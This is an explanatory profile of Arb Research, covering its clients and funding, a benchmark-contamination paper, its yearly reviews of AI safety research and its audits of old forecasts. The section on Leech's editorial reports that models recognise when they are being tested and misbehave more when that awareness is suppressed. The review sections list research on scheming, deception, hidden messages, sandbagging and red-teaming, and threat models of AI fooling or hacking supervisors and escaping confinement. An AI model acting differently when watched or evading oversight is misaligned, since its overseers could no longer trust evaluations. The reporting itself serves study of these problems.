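# Arb Research: field reviews of AI safety and audits of forecasting records

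## What Arb Research is, who runs it and who pays for it

Arb Research is a small consultancy that does commissioned research, most often on artificial intelligence, forecasting and science. Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech founded it in 2021. That date comes from *Arb*, an entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and careers do the most good. The entry was last edited in October 2022, from Leech's own account. Outside its clients, the firm is known mainly for a yearly list of who is working on what in AI safety, two studies of how well forecasters have done, and an evaluation of AI Safety Camp, a training programme for new researchers.

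AI safety research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and to catch or contain them when they don't. Some of it is experimental, such as tracing how a trained model arrives at its answers, or checking whether it behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. Some of it is theory about systems more capable than today's. The researchers work at companies, universities and small charities, and they publish in blog posts as readily as in journals, so no library database covers the field. A newcomer choosing a project, or a foundation choosing what to fund, therefore needs a survey compiled by hand.

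Funders want track records because much of the case for spending on AI safety rests on predictions about technology that does not exist yet, and anyone acting on such predictions has reason to ask how earlier ones turned out. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving since November 2025), wrote an essay on that question, drawing on Arb's scoring of predictions by Isaac Asimov and other science fiction writers. Training programmes are hard to judge because the careers they are meant to produce take years to develop, and some graduates would have entered the field anyway.

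### The people

In 2022, Arb advertised for researchers in the forum thread *Who's hiring?*, describing itself as "a new research consultancy" that had worked on forecasting, vaccine strategy, AI risk, economics, grantmaking and large-scale data collection in its first six months. In the same notice, which also appears in *All of Arb's Comments + Replies*, Arb told applicants that "consulting is reactive" but that it had plenty of its own ideas, which a recruit could help shape.

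Leech has a doctorate in AI from Bristol, although Foresight Institute's *Gavin Leech* lists its topics as epidemiology, metascience (the study of how science works) and machine learning. According to Institute for Progress' *Misha Yagudin*, Yagudin also co-runs Samotsvety Forecasting, a group of forecasters, and co-founded Quantified Intuitions, a nonprofit concerned with how people reason. The Samotsvety role gives one of Arb's founders a professional stake in how much people trust skilled generalist forecasters, which matters when reading Arb's work on forecasting.

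For about three years, at least one founder was always part-time. Leech wrote in a personal newsletter, *August and Tiber* (2024), that both first worked on Arb full-time in July 2024, and that they spent a week in Copenhagen deciding whether to "scale or maximise fun". By September they had hired someone to run operations, so one person no longer had to keep track of the whole company, Leech wrote in *September* (2024).

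It is slightly less clear who runs the firm now. Longterm Wiki's *Arb Research* preserves a copy of the firm's home page from 20 March 2026, which is signed by Leech and Charles Dillon but not Yagudin. Yet Arb's review of 2025 credits 27 people by first name, with Yagudin second and no Charles among them. The signature therefore probably changed in the winter of 2025–26, though it is weak evidence of who owns or manages the company. Dillon appears to be the London quantitative trader who posts on the forum LessWrong as CharlesD and once did forecasting research as a volunteer for Rethink Priorities, a think tank close to effective altruism.

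### Clients and funders

In its December 2025 review, which survives in Longterm Wiki's *Arb Research Work Portfolio*, Arb reported that most of the year's work "was again private" and that it had completed 37 projects with 4.8 full-time equivalents (one full-time equivalent is the work of one person employed full time for a year). If all of that labour went into projects, the average project took just under seven weeks of one person's time, and the average contributor worked about two months over the year. Arb therefore has a small core and many part-time contributors.

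Outsiders can judge only the minority of Arb's work that is published, and they have no reason to think it is representative. Private clients choose whether their reports are published. The public work leans towards projects that were funded by grants or that staff did unpaid because they wanted to know the answer. Outsiders can't tell from the public record whether this is the firm's best work or the work with the smallest budgets.

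The home page lists eight clients:

- Stripe, the payments company, which also has a publishing arm
- the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank on AI and national competitiveness
- Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt
- Renaissance Philanthropy, which designs and runs science funds for donors
- the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University
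- FAR AI, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory
- the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank on innovation policy
- Coefficient Giving

Arb lists these names without prices or dates. It wrote in its 2022 hiring notice that it was working with Schmidt Futures and with Emergent Ventures, a grant programme at Mercatus, on their AI talent programme. One contract with a public price is the $10,000 evaluation of AI Safety Camp, which involved a conflict of interest.

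Besides selling reports to clients, Arb receives money from funders, who support the firm itself or pay for work that anyone can read. The known sums from funders are small. Open Philanthropy recommended $25,000 for Arb to hire additional staff, in a grant that Longterm Wiki's grants list dates to February 2023. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under growing the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks, and described Arb as serving nonprofits "largely within the effective altruism community". A second Open Philanthropy grant, of $5,000, went towards updating Arb's 2023 review of AI safety research. Arb also raised money for the 2024 edition on Manifund, a website where donors back projects in public, and Leech reported in the newsletter's third issue that a private donor saw the appeal and covered the rest.

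The two Open Philanthropy grants come to $30,000, which would support a staff of 4.8 for only a few weeks, so consulting must fund the firm. Arb therefore depends on repeat business from a fairly small set of foundations and think tanks, some of which fund the researchers its public reviews describe. Coefficient Giving is both a client and a grantmaker. These ties give Arb an incentive to soften its findings, though they don't show that it ever has. The firm has thought about the general problem, and in an early forum comment it proposed that somebody evaluate large foundations the way GiveWell evaluates charities, arguing that megadonors deserve even more scrutiny.

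### Other published work

Arb's public list of work includes a review of generative biology, a study of the economics of elite education, a search for places to run clinical trials, and a collection of 200 scientific breakthroughs from 2025. Arb also wrote the research questions behind a series on the future of AI that Metaculus, a forecasting platform, launched in March 2024. Three larger projects have reached a wider audience.

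*The Scaling Era* (Stripe Press, 2025) is a book on current AI by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel with Leech, based largely on Patel's interviews. It began in the summer of 2024, when a client asked Leech to write a book in three weeks. Leech was still finalising the text that autumn.

The second is a paper on whether language models prefer text that language models wrote. Laurito, Davis, Grietzer and colleagues posted it as *AI-AI Bias* (2024) and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They had models choose between human-written and machine-written versions of texts about products and scientific papers. They also gave such choices to people, because preferring machine text would not be a bias if that text were simply better. The models mostly favoured text from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers worry that if AI agents make hiring or purchasing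 decisions, people who write without AI could lose out economically. Arb's part was limited, and its home page lists the paper under "technical writing".

The result drew a published critique, to which the authors replied. More recently, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed the same data and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text. The main finding still stands, but the preference may be for machine-written text in general, which wouldn't require a model to recognise its own writing.

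The third piece, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, February 2026), is the most purely Arb's. Five of its seven authors work there, and the firm lists it as pro bono. It concerns benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions that developers use to compare models. If a model's training text includes the questions, a good score may only reflect memorization, so developers filter that text for matching strings of words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues looked for what these filters miss. They call a training item a "semantic duplicate" if it shares a test question's underlying task but words it differently, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other.

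They searched the data behind Olmo 3, a model whose makers publish its training data. Their budget covered a random 1% of the pretraining text (the large general corpus a model is trained on first) and all of the post-training data (the smaller curated sets used afterwards), about 260 gigabytes in total. An embedding model turned each passage into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for passages with similar content. Arb overstated the coverage when it announced the paper, writing of embedding "the entire training corpus". For two programming benchmarks, the team took up to 100 candidates per question and dataset from the closest 0.1% of passages and used one of Google's Gemini models to judge whether each was a true duplicate. A hand check of 190 pairs found that the Gemini model rarely raised false alarms but missed a fair number of partial matches, so the counts are probably too low.

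Every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. All the standard filters together removed only 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and under 1% of the MBPP ones. The team also found word-for-word copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in one of the post-training datasets. The Olmo developers have since fixed this error.

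Finding duplicates does not prove that they raise scores, so Spiesberger and colleagues gave Olmo 3 further training on duplicates of half of a benchmark's questions. They then tested it on that "seen" half, the "unseen" half and a related control benchmark. They use "shallow generalization" to mean a gain on the unseen half with none on the control, where the model has improved at the test but not at the skill. MuSR, in the first row below, consists of reasoning problems set in short stories. The figures are percentages of correct answers, with ranges where the team tried several kinds of duplicate.

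| Benchmark | Before | After exact duplicates (seen / unseen) | After semantic duplicates (seen / unseen) | Control, before and after semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 85.7–87.5 / 86.0–87.9 | 28.3, then 28.3–29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 28.0–39.2 / 28.4–36.8 | 50.1, then 49.3–50.7 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 55.3, then 67.0 |

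Only the MuSR results fit the thesis neatly. Semantic duplicates helped as much as exact ones there, even on questions the model had never seen in any form. Training on passages that were similar but not duplicates had almost no effect, so a shared topic can't explain the gain. But Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the MuSR control to begin with, so the lack of change there is weak evidence, as the paper acknowledges. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates hardly helped, and one combination hurt performance. On MBPP, the control score rose by almost 12 points, which looks more like real learning than shallow generalization. The evidence that duplicates can inflate a score is good, but the evidence that the inflation stays within one benchmark is much weaker.

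In a last experiment, the team tested how much a realistic dose of duplicates would matter. From the MBPP search they estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training items duplicate any given test question. They mixed MuSR duplicates into ordinary training data at that rate. After ten passes through the data, scores on unseen questions were 10 to 11 percentage points higher than after clean training, in Olmo 3 and in two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Part of the gap for Olmo 3 came from its scores falling in the clean run. The rate is realistic for MBPP, but the team had found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data they searched. The experiment therefore measures what would happen to MuSR if it were as exposed as MBPP, whose simple exercises are very common.

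Arb presents the paper as the start of a programme to split AI's benchmark gains into four parts: memorised tests, deliberately trained narrow skills, sophisticated pattern-matching close to the training data, and generalization well beyond it. The authors are wary of how people will use this first paper. They call the gains confounded, not illusory. They also say they could detect the problem in Olmo 3 only because its developers publish their data, so it would be unfair to conclude that Olmo 3 is worse than models whose data outsiders can't search.

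## The yearly reviews of AI safety research

Leech opened the first shallow review, in late 2023, by arguing that nobody can allocate a field's resources well without knowing how they are allocated now. Leech wrote that most existing maps of alignment research were too old to help, and that the field had no common record of what people were doing, what they had abandoned, or which ideas had only been renamed. In the five years since Leech had joined the field, all the active agendas had been replaced.

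The remedy was a long index that readers could search for a name or a half-remembered idea. Each entry covers an agenda, a line of research with its own goal and account of why the work should help. An agenda can span several teams, and one person can work on several agendas. The first edition included any agenda Leech had heard of that at least one person had recently worked on. Leech guessed that the post still contained more than ten false claims and encouraged readers to point them out.

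Two editions have followed: *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). The 2024 edition is by technicalities, Stag and colleagues. Some of them use forum names, and "technicalities" is Leech's.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Leech and others | Leech, Stag, Stephen McAleese, jordinne, David Mathers | A team at Arb |
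| Who paid | Nobody | Manifund donors, Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving |
| Links | About 200 | About 300 | About 800 |
| Time per entry | Not stated | About one hour | About two hours |
| Main categories | Understand existing models; control them; make AI solve the problem; theory | Much the same | Black-box; white-box; safety by construction; make AI solve it; theory; multi-agent; evaluations |
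| Sums of money | Where known | Where known | Dropped |

"Shallow" is a fair description, because the team are not specialists in most of what they cover and spent two hours on each of about 70 agendas. That adds up to less than a month of one person's time, though collecting the papers took more.

No 2026 edition seems to have come out by early December 2026, but one may still be coming, since the last two both appeared in the second half of December. In a comment on Manifund, Leech backed funding for "Stephen [presumably McAleese] and the crew", who had done most of the work on past editions, and said that neither Leech nor Arb would take any of the money. A fourth edition might therefore not be an Arb publication.

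### How the team built the 2025 edition

The 2025 edition covers work made public between 30 November 2024 and 30 November 2025. To collect candidates, Arb Research took every paper on arXiv, where most AI researchers post their work, that had "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract. The team added all papers by about 120 known safety researchers, all posts on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for specialists), all LessWrong posts about AI, four link collections maintained by individuals, and the pages of several conferences. They also promise "a year's worth of Twitter" in the introduction, but describe that search as "ad hoc" in the methods section, so the Twitter coverage was probably patchy.

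To sort the papers, the team first drafted a list of agendas from the 2024 edition and the first papers they found. After collecting about 300 links by hand, they wrote software to crawl and scrape the rest. Language models extracted details from each page, discarded irrelevant links and proposed an agenda for each of the others. The models missed things in systematic ways, so people reviewed and reclassified the filtered links. The team also tried having a model build the whole taxonomy from the papers, but disliked the result. About 700 links remained from the scrape, and later additions presumably account for the rest of the 800.

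Team members then divided up the agendas, splitting and merging them as they wrote. Ten friends in the field reviewed a draft of about 80 pages, and the team asked 50 technical researchers to look over the parts they knew best. Arb published the result as a forum post, a spreadsheet and a website, along with the code and about 3,300 candidate links. Readers who suspect that a paper was unfairly left out can check the links to see whether the team saw it.

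The checks failed in at least one entry. The review lists AE Studio, a consultancy with an alignment research group, under "neglected approaches". A commenter from the group pointed out that all three of its listed outputs had working links but invented titles. The listed critique did not exist, and its web address was an obvious placeholder. When another reader asked how much of the post AI had written, team member Tomáš Gavenčiak replied that the team had written all of it themselves and had noted their specific uses of language models.

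That reply is hard to reconcile with the AE Studio entry. A model used only to copy details from a page might garble a title, but it shouldn't invent a critic. Nobody has established how many other entries have the same fault. The links seem more reliable than the text that accompanies them, so readers should open a paper before citing it from the list.

### One entry in detail: machine unlearning

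Machine unlearning means removing particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Each entry has a "theory of change", a short case for why the work would help. For unlearning, it is that a model may learn dangerous things, such as virology, hacking or how its own safety controls work, and that erasing them afterwards is much cheaper than retraining. Arb Research adds that developers could instead intervene during pretraining so the model never learns them, and imagines extending the method to tendencies such as deception.

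The entry names 16 researchers and lists 18 outputs. One is a software framework, five are mostly black-box work (which treats the model as a system with inputs and outputs), eight are mostly white-box work (which looks inside it), and four concern pretraining. The funders include Coefficient Giving, the MacArthur Foundation, the British and Canadian AI safety institutes, and companies. Readers can check these details, but deciding what to include took judgment. The entry gives only one critique, a paper arguing that existing tests of unlearning are inconclusive. This understates the field's doubts about its own work, since two of the listed outputs are titled *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* and *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*.

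The other fields are the team's judgement:

- **Target case** is how hard alignment would have to be for the agenda to matter, on a scale borrowed from the researcher Richard Ngo. In the optimistic case, for instance, models' written reasoning is faithful and deception is hard for them. In the worst case, models seek power and deceive in ways that are difficult to detect. Unlearning is marked "pessimistic", which lies between the two.
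- **Approach** also comes from Ngo. Unlearning counts as "cognitive", meaning that it studies the algorithms inside a model, and as "engineering", meaning that it adjusts outputs by trial and error.
- **Problems addressed** are three: a superintelligence could hack the software that supervises it, a confined AI could escape, and humanlike minds are not necessarily safe. The first two make sense, since a model that has forgotten how to hack is easier to contain. The entry gives no reason for the third.
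- **Staff** is 10 to 50 full-time equivalents, so the top of the range is five times the bottom.

These judgements can change quickly when someone with inside knowledge reads them. Alex Altair, who runs a small theory group, corrected its 2024 entry. Altair said that the group's target case was "pessimistic", not "worst-case", that one listed problem did not belong, and that the average staff that year was two. The editors accepted the changes. Most entries have had no public correction, which might mean that they were right or that nobody checked them.

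### Counting agendas by problem

The list of problems comes from a 2023 post by David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad. The review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), presents the 13 problems as the core challenges in one view of the field, which it labels "orthodox". The team guessed which of these problems each agenda would affect if it succeeded. In the table, a "pivotal process" is a course of action large enough to prevent an AI catastrophe.

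| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training generalise wrongly to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence can fool human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence can hack software supervisors | 13 |
| Very different goals lead to the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 8 |
| A confined AI might escape | 8 |
| Corrigibility (accepting shutdown or correction) is unnatural for a goal-directed agent | 6 |
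| Pivotal processes should be fair and sane | 4 |
| Humans cannot bargain as equals with a superintelligence | 3 |
| Humanlike minds are not necessarily safe | 3 |
| Someone else will deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| Pivotal processes require dangerous capabilities | 1 |
| Pivotal processes need plans too complex for people to check | 0 |

The top three problems account for 79 of the 128 assignments. Corrigibility has a quarter as many agendas as value specification, which suggests that few distinct lines of work address it. These counts don't measure how many researchers work on each problem, because an agenda with one part-time theorist counts as much as one with a hundred engineers.

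The counts also depend on how finely the team divides the field. Evaluations of situational awareness, hidden messages, deception, scheming and deliberate underperformance are listed separately, and all five count towards "can fool human supervisors". In 2024 a single entry covered most capability and safety evaluations, and its authors did not assign it to any problem, calling it "a barometer for risk". The low figures for pivotal processes mostly reflect the decision to leave out policy, and the 2024 authors had warned that those problems were largely outside their scope.

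The table leaves out the agenda with the most people, "iterative alignment", because its 2025 entries list no orthodox problems. Iterative alignment means training a model towards better outputs, which is what most company post-training teams do. According to the 2024 review, this work implicitly questions the orthodox framing.

### What grew and what stopped

Evaluations grew most visibly, from three entries in 2024 to twelve in 2025, and the team made them a main category. "Various redteams", which covers attempts to make models misbehave, has 57 outputs, and capability evaluations have 34. Both counts are slightly inflated because each list repeats some items and includes a funder's call for research proposals.

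The increase from 300 links to 800 is a poor measure of the field's growth. Arb Research estimates that growth at around 20% a year, which alone would have brought the list to about 360 links. The rest of the increase must come mainly from searching harder. Staff estimates are no better for spotting trends. The figure for iterative alignment went from "1000+" in 2024 to ">500" in 2025, much more likely because the team guessed differently than because half the workforce left.

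Changes in the categories are more informative. The 2025 edition has new sections on training data, the written rules that companies give their models, and "character training", which shapes a model's persona. Another new section covers researchers who start from groups of interacting AIs and people instead of a single model. In interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, a Google DeepMind team gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders after poor results on practical tasks. These tools split a model's internal activity into readable features. Other groups kept working on them, and the section on such methods still lists 44 outputs.

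Few agendas have ended outright. The 2025 review's "graveyard" lists two entries, half of Meta's research laboratory FAIR and an effort to build a science of evaluations. Three more groups had no public output that year. The 2024 graveyard included Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the name of OpenAI's Superalignment team. One reader objected that OpenAI had dissolved the team itself, not just the name. An editor replied that the research continued elsewhere, and the reader agreed. It is sensible to treat an agenda as active if its research continues elsewhere, but this makes abandoned agendas hard to count.

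### Leech's editorial

The review mostly avoids judging the quality of the work. Leech gave his opinions in *AI in 2025* (2025), an essay that grew too long for the post. On safety, he argued that the world relies on a combination of techniques that everyone admits are individually weak. He also argued that models had not become much harder to trick, and that the practical gains came from separate filter models placed around them.

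The essay is most pessimistic about evaluations, the part of the field that had grown most. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 58% of the time, compared with 22% for the earlier Opus 4.1. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with that awareness, misbehaviour in artificial scenarios designed to elicit it rose from zero to between 1% and 9%. A model may therefore behave well in a test partly because it recognises that it is being tested. Leech also noted that developers sometimes gave outside testers only a week to test a model before release.

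For Leech, the "great safety discovery of the year" was that bad traits are correlated in current models. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it worse in many unrelated ways. This is a security hole, but Leech counted it as good news overall, because developers might be able to use the same correlation to improve many traits at once.

Leech judged that AI had become much more impressive in 2025 but not proportionally more useful. The three composite measures Leech distrusted least showed progress as fast as in any earlier period, but Leech was not convinced by them. One commenter replied that the essay dramatically understated what the year had felt like for programmers, and events in 2026 have supported the commenter's view. Leech also wanted to give a number for whether 2025 made the world safer on balance, but couldn't.

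### What the reviews leave out

The 2025 edition excludes misuse, policy, strategy, AI rights and general capability tests, among many other topics. It therefore doesn't help a foundation choose between interpretability and lobbying, which is a large part of the allocation problem that Leech set out in 2023. The exclusions matter little to a foundation choosing between two interpretability projects.

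Arb Research says it tries to include early, hard-to-explain technical research but generally fails, and mostly captures "legible work on legible problems". It uses only public information, so it misses much of what happens inside companies. It can also easily miss academics who don't use the field's vocabulary, even though it searches for "steerability".

The reviews also leave out known researchers by accident. The 2024 edition omitted Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces social instincts and what that implies for AI, although the 2023 edition had included him. Byrnes mentioned this in the comments, and the editors restored the section. The 2025 team warns readers not to treat an omission as strong evidence that someone's work is irrelevant.

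Corrections don't always carry over from one year to the next. In the comments on the 2024 edition, a reader reposted a 2023 comment pointing out that a supposed critique of one agenda was actually a summary of it. Someone contributing to the project also complained that another critique listed for that agenda, by Adam Gleave of FAR AI, was too vague to include. The editors kept the critique and put the complaint in a footnote, partly because it came from a contributor.

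The most serious gap in the reviews is information about funding. The 2024 edition was meant to show funders what others had already paid for, but says this "proves to be hard". It gives $4,885,349 for Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, because its grants were public. For Anthropic it gives only $4 billion, with the share spent on safety unknown. The figures were most exact for the smallest sums. The 2025 edition stopped compiling them. It still names funders and estimates staff, so a donor can see who is active in an area, but not whether another $1 million would double its budget or barely change it.

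One critic argued against publishing the list, because its length makes people think there has been a lot of progress. The team disagreed in the 2024 review, but warned readers that "activity is not the same as progress".

### Who uses them

Newcomers are the clearest audience. People answering requests for career advice on the EA Forum and LessWrong linked to the 2024 edition at least four times between May and July 2025. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, paid the $8,000 minimum that the 2024 edition needed to go ahead. Nanda wrote in *5 homegrown EA projects seeking small donors* that such collections help newcomers mostly by listing every area worth considering, with key links, and that the first edition drew enough traffic to justify an update. Leech quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, on the Manifund fundraising page, *Shallow review of AI safety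 2024*, as wanting posts like these reviews "every few months".

There is much less evidence that the reviews have changed where money goes. Funders have paid for them and praised them, but that doesn't show that any funder moved a grant because of one. Much of the praise also comes from people inside the field, such as Nanda, who is one of the researchers the reviews list.

Readers have repeatedly asked for a version they could correct throughout the year, and after the 2025 edition the team replied that they were considering a continuous one. They also expect the field to outgrow a list compiled by hand, even with help from language models. Leech commented on Manifund that anyone could now generate such a review with AI, but that people would probably still have to rethink the categories.

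## Two studies of how well forecasters did

Arb finished two studies of forecasting in the first half of 2022. For Karnofsky, it scored decades-old predictions by three science fiction writers. For Open Philanthropy, it reviewed the evidence on whether skilled generalist forecasters beat subject experts.

### Scoring Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in human history. Many people, among them the economist Tyler Cowen, had responded by asking how well past thinkers had predicted the future, including those not famous for being right. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (June 2022), Karnofsky therefore looked for people who had predicted things somewhat like advances in AI and had probably given them some thought, but who were famous for something else. Karnofsky remembered the phrase "Big Three" from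 discussions of mid-century science fiction, googled it, and chose the three writers it referred to, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

Arb ignored their fiction. For the report, Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, the team collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction. They pulled out predictions with pattern-matching software and by hand, dropped any that had no bearing on technology, and hired contractors to help score the rest. They recorded four things about each one:

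- **Horizon:** how many years ahead it looked. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally filled in the average from the same writer's dated ones.
- **Outcome:** right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss".
- **Subject:** what technology could do, how it would affect the economy, or how it would affect culture.
- **Difficulty:** 1 for something already generally known, 2 for expert consensus, 3 for speculation that followed a trend, 4 for a claim above trend or oddly detailed, and 5 for "prescient", with no trend to go on.

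In 1964, for example, Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use a telephone's screen to study documents and read books as well as to see the caller. The prediction was made 50 years ahead and was only about technology, and Arb scored it as right, with a difficulty of at least 4. It therefore counts as a success in every row of Asimov's column below.

The figures are Karnofsky's. The hit rate is the number of correct predictions divided by the total number of correct and incorrect ones, excluding ambiguous cases. The last row counts ambiguous cases as misses.

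| Predictions | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 30 or more years ahead | 23 of 52 (44%) | 129 of 277 (47%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| Technology alone | 11 of 15 (73%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Difficulty 4 or 5 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |
| Difficult, technology alone, clearly dated | 5 of 6 (83%) | 6 of 11 (55%) | 0 of 1 |
| All, with ambiguous cases as misses | 23 of 66 (35%) | 129 of 325 (40%) | 19 of 67 (28%) |

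Arb's report breaks down the same data differently, so its percentages may not match these. Karnofsky also left out the few predictions that looked less than 30 years ahead, and Arb kept changing scores after publication. It paid readers $5 for each spreadsheet cell they persuaded it to correct. One reader challenged Heinlein's prediction that a giant electronic brain would control all aircraft, which Arb had marked right because of autopilot and similar systems. Arb changed the score to ambiguous, but the reader still thought the prediction was clearly wrong.

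Asimov's 83% rests on only six predictions, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. In the larger samples, all three writers were more accurate about what technology could do than about how it would affect society. Without the purely technological predictions, Asimov's hit rate falls to 32%, Clarke's to 40% and Heinlein's to 19%.

### From science fiction writers to AI forecasts

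Karnofsky judged Asimov "quite impressive", Heinlein unserious, and Clarke hard to judge but solid overall. The three had mostly guessed off the cuff, giving no probabilities and showing little of their reasoning. Forecasts of transformative AI (AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did) draw on surveys of hundreds of researchers and on reports that took thousands of hours. Karnofsky therefore expected these forecasts to do better, but argued that even Asimov's hit rate would justify taking the "most important century" idea seriously.

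Karnofsky saw a similar pattern in older studies. Assessors had judged that about 45% of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1960s book *The Year 2000* were accurate. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were true about as often as they were false, but those for 2019 were false almost three times as often as they were true. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy concluded that Kahn and Wiener had been grossly overconfident. Karnofsky agreed that past forecasters were overconfident, but thought they could still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of coming true.

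This is reasonable evidence against the claim that nobody can know anything about the distant future, but it doesn't give the probability that any particular forecast is right. Asimov's 44% is an average over the predictions he chose to make, which ranged from unmanned landings on Mars to hovering vehicles. Transformative AI is a bigger claim than almost any of them.

It is also hard to say what a good hit rate would be. Getting half right is impressive only if the predictions were less likely than a coin flip to come true. Karnofsky acknowledged that there was no clear benchmark and asked readers to look at the predictions themselves. The difficulty scale helps less than it seems to, because the scorers already knew the outcomes, and people rarely call a failed prediction "prescient". If the scale worked, hit rates should fall as difficulty rises. Heinlein's did, but Asimov's and Clarke's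 rose. That could be chance, since there were few difficult predictions, but hindsight would produce the same pattern.

The choice of writers may also be less neutral than Karnofsky hoped. Readers tend to forget science fiction whose imagined future now looks silly, so the Big Three may owe some of their lasting fame to good foresight.

### Dan Luu's critique

In September 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu published *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, which scored well-known futurists from a list on Wikipedia. Among those who had made enough checkable predictions, the highest accuracy was 10%, and Kurzweil's was 7%. Luu accepted that the three writers Arb assessed had done significantly better, but accused Karnofsky of "rounding up" their results.

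One complaint was that near misses should count as wrong. As the last row of the table shows, counting every ambiguous case as wrong lowers Asimov's score by nine percentage points, Clarke's by seven and Heinlein's by three, which doesn't change the overall results much.

Luu's complaint about vagueness is more serious. Arb had given the score "unambiguously right" to a prediction that society "may well" make full use of computers' ability to foster creativity, though no outcome could have refuted it. It gave the same score to a passage on computers in professional sport that consists mostly of questions. Arb had itself warned that the predictions were usually very vague. Luu objected that Karnofsky nonetheless used the hit rates to defend modern forecasts, which state dates and probabilities. Luu didn't rescore the full set, so it's unclear how far the rates would fall under stricter rules.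 Such rules also have a drawback, because refusing to score any prediction that contains a "may" leaves only the confident ones.

Luu also doubted that today's AI forecasts are much better than the old ones. A long report with probabilities is no more reliable than a guess if its answer depends on a made-up number. Luu's example was the future price of computing power in a well-known Open Philanthropy forecast. Physics and past trends constrain that number more than Luu acknowledged, but it was still a rough guess by someone outside the chip industry.

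Linch (2022) shared Luu's post on the EA Forum in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu*. Zach Stein-Perlman, who hadn't read the post, replied that past bad predictions should barely change anyone's view of a careful modern analysis. A reader who knows the subject can judge the reasoning directly. That seems right, but by the same logic Asimov's successful predictions shouldn't count for much either.

Leech's experience suggests that the scoring depends heavily on interpretation. On a personal site, Leech called it "the maddest thing I will ever be paid to do" and recalled often smirking at a claim, then realising that it had come true under a different name. Scorers will be too harsh if they miss such matches, or too generous if they look for them too eagerly.

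### Automating the method

The project took about eight person-weeks, so repeating it for other thinkers would take a lot of work. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* (2025), Jonny Spicer tried using language models for part of that work. Spicer works at Sage, which builds forecasting tools. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, read a newspaper article by Asimov in which Arb had found 14 predictions. GPT-4o was less consistent, finding between 6 and 17 predictions across runs, while o1 found between 12 and 17. In a run that Spicer considered typical, the models found 10 of Arb's 14 predictions and gave 7 of those the same score as Arb did.

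This result is promising but limited. Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the models' scores closer to Arb's, so the agreement is not independent evidence that either set of scores is right. The test used one article with fairly explicit predictions and left out the difficulty ratings. It also did not include collecting the texts, which had taken five of Arb's eight person-weeks.

Karnofsky's argument would gain more from a similar audit of past forecasts about AI. Arb doesn't appear to have published one.

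### Do top forecasters beat experts?

Most of the accurate predictors in Luu's study had deep knowledge of their subject. A few months earlier, Arb had reviewed the evidence for the view that general forecasting skill matters more than subject knowledge.

That view grew out of a four-year tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and each year named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". The story spread that these amateurs had done 30% better than intelligence analysts with access to secret information. If superforecasters also beat experts in general, a foundation with questions about AI might do better to ask them than to ask AI researchers.

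technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, spent about two person-weeks looking for studies that tested the idea. They were 99% confident that skilled forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple statistical models. On experts they found surprisingly few studies, many of them poor.

Researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a yes-or-no question it is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Some researchers add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score but leaves percentage comparisons unchanged.

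Researchers also need a way to combine many opinions into one forecast. In a prediction market, people trade on outcomes and the price serves as the probability. In a prediction pool, each person states a probability and a formula combines them. Good Judgment's most accurate formula gave extra weight to people with good records, relevant expertise and certain psychological profiles. It then pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%, on the reasoning that each person has only part of the evidence and so tends to be too cautious. A common way to do this is to multiply the log-odds by a constant. With a constant of 1.5, a forecast of 80% becomes 89%.

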